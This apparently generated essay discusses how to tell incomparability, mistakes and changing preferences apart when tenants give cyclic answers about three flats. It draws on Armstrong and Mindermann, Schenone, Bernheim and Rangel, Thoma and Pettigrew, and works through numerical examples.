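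Of the 40 questions about B, 20 gave the journey time first and 20 gave the floor area first. Marta picked B 10 times when the journey time came first and 7 times when the floor area did. Even if the order had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time. With only 40 answers, a small effect of order is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

The investigator now adds two answers, "equally good" and "I can't rank these", and asks each question ten more times. Marta prefers A+ to A every time. She answers "I can't rank these" 8 times for A and B and 7 times for A+ and B. She uses "equally good" only when the investigator asks her to compare a flat with itself, so she seems to be paying attention.

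Before showing her the conflict, the investigator checks that she knows the rent, travel costs and journey time for each flat, and can apply transitivity to an unrelated example. She gets everything right. She then sees three of her answers that form a cycle, together with some that don't conflict. She changes her answer from B over A+ to A+ over B, which puts A+ first. A week later, the investigator shows her the same answers, and this time she changes A over B to B over A, which puts B first. Both times she says she had picked a flat only because the form required it.

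The best diagnosis is that Marta can't compare the small flat with either version of the large one. She knew the facts and didn't correct her answers the same way twice, which counts against a mistake, and her answers didn't shift in a consistent direction with time or wording. But she may have a ranking that she can't work out.

### A respondent whose answers fit two explanations

Another tenant, Jonas, answers the same 40 questions about B. When the journey time comes first, he picks B 18 times out of 20. When the floor area comes first, he picks the large flat 17 times out of 20. If the investigator always put the floor area first for A and B and the journey time first for A+ and B, Jonas would give circular answers about 77% of the time (0.85 × 0.9). This assumes that he always prefers A+ to A and that the order affects both questions about B equally.

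Jonas also knows the costs. When he can decline to choose, he says he can't rank the flats in half of the questions about B. When he sees that two of his answers conflict, he says both seemed right at the time and doesn't change them.

A man choosing between two flats may have no preference and simply pick the one that does better on whatever he reads first. Or reading about the journey first may give him a real but short-lived preference for flat B. If he would follow the first fact seven times out of eight without a preference, and would mistakenly choose against a short-lived preference one time in eight, then each answer he gives when forced to choose has the same probability under both explanations. Repeating these questions therefore can't tell the two explanations apart.

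Asking Jonas to pay for his choice doesn't help much either. Suppose he has just picked B, and the investigator raises its rent by 20 euros. If he prefers B fairly strongly, he will keep it. But if he can't compare the flats, an extra 20 euros doesn't make B worse than the large flat, so he may keep it too. He often says he can't rank them, which slightly favours incomparability, though someone who remembered preferring each flat at different times might say the same.

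Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, gives a reason to expect such cases. If a person's desires don't settle how much space is worth an hour of commuting, any preference she forms is partly arbitrary, and something in the context may determine which one she forms. Both accounts of Jonas could then be true, because the wording can change his preference only while his desires leave the trade-off unsettled.

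An unsettled trade-off can also produce a cycle that looks like a stable preference. As Thoma points out, someone who doesn't know how to weigh the features of different flats might count advantages instead, which is the majority rule that May tested with marriage partners. With some sets of three flats, she would repeat the same cycle every time and might never say that she can't rank them. The investigator would have to ask how she decided, and whether she would keep her rule after seeing that it produces a cycle.

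### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

All four checks rely on assumptions about how preferences lead to answers. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that nobody can learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. They were writing about computer programs that try to infer people's aims from their behaviour, but the argument applies to any observer.

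They describe a person as a pair. One part is her preferences, R. The other is a planner, p, which turns preferences into behaviour and includes all her errors and biases. Her behaviour is p(R), and an observer sees only this result. Suppose a tenant always picks B over A+. At least three pairs would produce this:

- She prefers B, and picks what she prefers.
- She prefers A+, and always picks what she likes less.
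- She has no preferences, and picks B out of fixed habit.

We can extend each pair to cover everything else she does, so watching her for longer won't help. Her behaviour is compatible with any preferences, because we can always suppose that her planner doesn't use them.

A natural reply is that we should accept the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Write −R for the exact opposite of her preferences, and −p for a planner that treats any preferences as if they were their opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

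(−p)(−R) = p(R).

The reversed pair produces the same behaviour, and a program that describes the original pair needs only two extra minus signs to describe the reversed one. Simplicity therefore gives us almost no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most of us would find reasonable is more complicated than odd ones such as pure habit, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. This is less certain than the point about reversed preferences, since a complicated explanation could still be the shortest way to describe complicated behaviour.

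One of their examples is a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want the money, and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call is consistent with wanting to win and with wanting to lose. We could learn more by seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that people who know the facts usually do what they want.

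Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which preferences are likely. For the flats, we might assume that people prefer a lower rent when nothing else differs. Then Marta, who picked A+ over A 20 times out of 20, can't be someone who always picks what she likes less. We also have to assume that she doesn't start choosing in reverse whenever B is an option. Such assumptions can be simple even when the preferences they help to identify are complicated, as *Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues for agents in general.

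Asking Marta which of her answers were mistakes doesn't avoid the problem, because her verdict is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can depend even on the order of the questions. If we call a choice a mistake because she would abandon it once she understood its implications, we are assuming that considered answers are better evidence than quick ones. That assumption seems sensible, but we can't prove it from her choices.

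L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a related difficulty about nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people towards one of them. As Pettigrew explains, a person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it led to an experience that changed her values, so her approval may not show that the nudge was legitimate. Likewise, a tenant who is glad a year later that she corrected her answer may have recognised a mistake, or she may have grown to like the flat she chose.

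### A definition that merges the explanations

Some researchers define incomplete preferences so broadly that the three explanations become hard to tell apart. For example, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, by Olivier Cailloux and Sébastien Destercke, counts anyone whose answers change with time or wording as having incomplete preferences.

They argue that many changes in stated preferences are too systematic to be random variation in how people express complete preferences. One example is the gap between people's direct choices and the preferences implied when they fill in a missing figure.

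The definition is easy to test, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether she can rely on an answer. But it puts Marta and Jonas in the same category as a tenant who firmly preferred A on Monday and B by Friday. The three need different help. Marta needs a way to choose without a ranking, Jonas might benefit from a more balanced description of the flats, and an adviser could simply ask the third tenant what she wants now.

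The definition also treats some mistakes as preferences. If someone counts the cost of a travel pass twice every time, however the investigator words the question, her attraction to B is stable and so meets the definition. Cailloux and Destercke mention that researchers can also narrow what they study, for example by looking only at choices and ignoring other judgements. Completeness is then easier to defend, but the conclusions cover less.

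### Which part of consistency has failed

The investigator can learn more by asking which flat a tenant would take if all three were on offer. Economists often test choices from menus of different sizes with the weak axiom of revealed preference. It requires that if someone picks x and rejects y from one menu, she never picks y from any menu that contains x. Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, shows that this axiom combines two requirements, which he separates into two new axioms:

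- **Axiom τ (tau):** her choices from pairs form a ranking, possibly with ties.
- **Axiom ρ (rho):** her choices from pairs explain her choices from larger menus, because she is willing to pick exactly those options that no other option on the menu beats in a pair.

Suppose we count both flats as acceptable to Marta whenever she wavers between them. Offered A+ and A, she takes only A+. Offered B with either A or A+, she would take either flat. Offered all three, she would take A+ or B. These are the two flats that nothing beats in a pair, so ρ holds. But τ fails, because A+ beats A and A is as acceptable as B, yet A+ doesn't beat B. Schenone gives the same pattern with a traveller who takes Amsterdam over Brussels but would accept either option when choosing between Korea and one of those cities.

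An example by Luce and Raiffa shows the opposite failure. A diner prefers chicken to steak tartare, but switches to the steak when he sees that the restaurant also serves frog legs, which he takes as a sign of a good kitchen. His choices from pairs may form a consistent ranking, so τ can hold, but ρ fails because the larger menu affected how he compared the first two dishes. If a tenant showed this pattern, the investigator should look for something in the longer list that changed her preference or told her something new.

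A tenant who firmly prefers A+ to A, A to B and B to A+ breaks both axioms. For each flat, there is another she prefers, so her choices from pairs can't explain whichever one she picks from all three. A single forced answer to each question always looks firm, even if she was guessing. To apply Schenone's distinction, the investigator therefore has to repeat the questions or let her select more than one flat.

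The distinction identifies where the failure is but doesn't explain it, because random mistakes could also make two flats look equally acceptable. Schenone also treats willingness to take either option as indifference, so in his framework Marta's preferences are complete by definition, and her inability to compare the flats counts as a failure of transitivity.

### Reversing the fewest answers

One way to advise a tenant or predict her choices when her answers conflict is to reverse as few answers as possible so that they all fit a ranking. An essay by niplav on the forum LessWrong describes this with a diagram in which an arrow connects each option to every option it beats. We look for the ranking whose arrows differ from the original ones in the fewest places. This makes sense if the conflict comes from mistakes and most answers are correct.

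Three flats can be ranked in six ways without ties. The table shows how many of the tenant's three original answers we would have to reverse to get each ranking.

| Ranking, best first | Answers to reverse | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A+, A, B | B over A+ | 1 |
| B, A+, A | A over B | 1 |
| A, B, A+ | A+ over A | 1 |
| A+, B, A | A over B, B over A+ | 2 |
| A, A+, B | A+ over A, B over A+ | 2 |
| B, A, A+ | A+ over A, A over B | 2 |

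Three rankings tie for the fewest changes. We can exclude the one that puts A first if we assume that nobody prefers the same flat at a higher rent. The other two put different flats first. Such ties are a known feature of the method, and niplav's version returns every tied ranking.

Repeating the questions can break the tie, but not always for a good reason. Ranking the flats A+, A, B would mean reversing 17 of Marta's 60 forced answers, compared with 19 for A+, B, A and 23 for B, A+, A. The method now gives a single best ranking, with A+ on top. But if she was in effect tossing a coin, that result is mostly luck, since B could have come first if only five of her 40 answers about B had gone the other way.

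Thoma calls the underlying error the precision fallacy. Even if Marta ought to have a complete and consistent ranking, it doesn't follow that she already has a particular one. Several may fit her desires equally well, and the rules of consistency don't determine which she should adopt. Economists who choose one for her may correct choices that aren't against her interests.

They may also choose according to their own values. An adviser who hates commuting will find it natural to treat the preference for A over B as the mistake. Thoma sees signs of this in policies that assume people really want the healthier snack, and in methods that correct people's choices towards risk neutrality. She accepts that there may be good reasons to favour health, but says economists should then admit they are no longer relying only on what people want.

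The method can also fail when someone has made a mistake. Suppose a tenant counts the travel pass twice whenever she compares a large flat with B, and so picks B both times. Her answers are consistent, so we would reverse none of them, though both choices of B may be wrong. If her preferences have changed, the method may restore an old one. An adviser who reversed her choice of B over A+ would recommend A+, the flat she wanted on Monday, even if she now wants B.

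### Keeping only the rankings that no choice contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) proposes a rule for ranking options without choosing between conflicting answers. Option x ranks above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, neither ranks above the other.

Bernheim and Rangel require a person's choice from every finite menu, so the original tenant's three answers about pairs aren't enough. We also need to know which flat she would pick from all three. Whichever she picks contradicts one of her earlier answers, so the cycle disappears.

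| Her pick from all three | Rankings that remain | Flats left unranked |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | A+ above A, A above B | A+ and B |
| A | A above B, B above A+ | A+ and A |
| B | B above A+, A+ above A | A and B |

The remaining rankings never form a cycle, but they may not be transitive. If she picks B from all three, B ranks above A+ and A+ ranks above A. But B doesn't rank above A, because she chose A when A and B were the only options.

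The rule gives a sensible result for Marta. Suppose she picks A+ six times and B four times in ten questions that offer all three flats. The only ranking left is A+ above A, so an adviser would tell her to avoid A when A+ is available and leave the choice between A+ and B to her. Thoma presents this rule as one of two broad options for people with unsettled desires, and its advantage is that it doesn't invent a ranking for them. The other option is to settle their rankings openly on grounds beyond what they want. She regards the choice between the two options as partly moral and political.

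The main objection is that the rule can leave too much undecided, because one slip is enough to remove a ranking. If someone prefers A+ to B but slips 10% of the time, she has an 88% chance of picking B at least once in 20 questions, which leaves the two flats unranked. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices might be almost useless as a guide if conflicts were everywhere. They therefore allow analysts to exclude some choices, such as those made by someone who was confused or manipulated. But an analyst can't decide which choices to exclude without a diagnosis.

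Bernheim and Rangel say they respect people's choices and don't claim to find the preferences behind them. The rule suits someone whose conflicting choices all deserve equal respect. If the tenant picked B over A+ only because she counted the travel pass twice, the rule counts that choice against A+, and she may end up in the wrong flat without any warning. If she changed her mind for good between Monday and Friday, the rule leaves A and B unranked, even though she now prefers B. Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of a choice as a circumstance of choosing, not a feature of the flat, so Monday's choice still counts unless the analyst has a reason to exclude it.

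### Weighing past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew's approach takes the change seriously. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, he describes a person who is thinking about becoming a parent as deciding on behalf of a collective of her past, present and future selves. She gives each self a weight and adds up how much each values an option:

V(x) = w₁V₁(x) + w₂V₂(x) + … + wₙVₙ(x),

where the weights add up to 1. If the outcomes are uncertain, she uses her present beliefs about how likely they are.

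The tenant valued A at 5 euros a month more than B on Monday and 25 euros less on Friday. A+ costs 20 euros a month less than A, so she valued it at 25 euros more than B on Monday and 5 euros less on Friday. If we give Monday's valuation weight w and Friday's weight 1 − w, A is worth 30w − 25 euros a month more than B, and A+ is worth 30w − 5 euros more than B.

| Weight on Monday's view | A compared with B | A+ compared with B | Ranking, best first |
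|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −22 euros | −2 euros | B, A+, A |
| 50% | −10 euros | +10 euros | A+, B, A |
| 90% | +2 euros | +22 euros | A+, A, B |

Every choice of weights gives a complete and transitive ranking. With equal weights, the ranking is one she held on neither day, and it reverses two of her three original answers. Someone looking for the fewest reversals would therefore never consider it. The calculation also requires the selves to measure value on the same scale. Rent provides one here, but a common scale is harder to find for decisions such as whether to have a child.

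The main objection is that the formula doesn't specify which weights she should use. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can make a binding promise to give 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets when he retires. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should follow his present values, and suggests that it is reasonable to give more weight to selves who resemble one's present self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will later want to give to charity. By the same reasoning, she should choose the portraits, though it seems at least as reasonable for her to defer to her more generous later self.

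Burri concludes that Pettigrew's theory can accommodate almost any decision and so offers limited practical guidance, although she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better. The tenant's ranking depends entirely on the weights, since A+ comes first only if Monday's view has a weight above one sixth. Her present and future preferences may deserve most of the weight when she is choosing where to live next year, but the formula doesn't require this.

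Weighting also gives poor results if her preferences haven't changed. Suppose A+ is worth 20 euros a month more to the tenant than B, but one day she counts an 80-euro travel pass twice and so values A+ at 60 euros less than B. If an adviser treats this as a change of view and gives the two valuations equal weight, A+ comes out 20 euros worse than B, and she takes the wrong flat because of an error the adviser could have corrected. Marta only picked at random, so her choices don't reflect different selves that an adviser could weight.

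An adviser doesn't always need to know which explanation is right. Marta's 60 forced answers rank A+ above A whether the adviser reverses as few of them as possible to make them consistent, keeps only the rankings that no choice contradicts, or combines her views from different days using any weights. The adviser can therefore safely tell her not to take A when A+ is available, and needs to know which explanation is right only to advise her about B.
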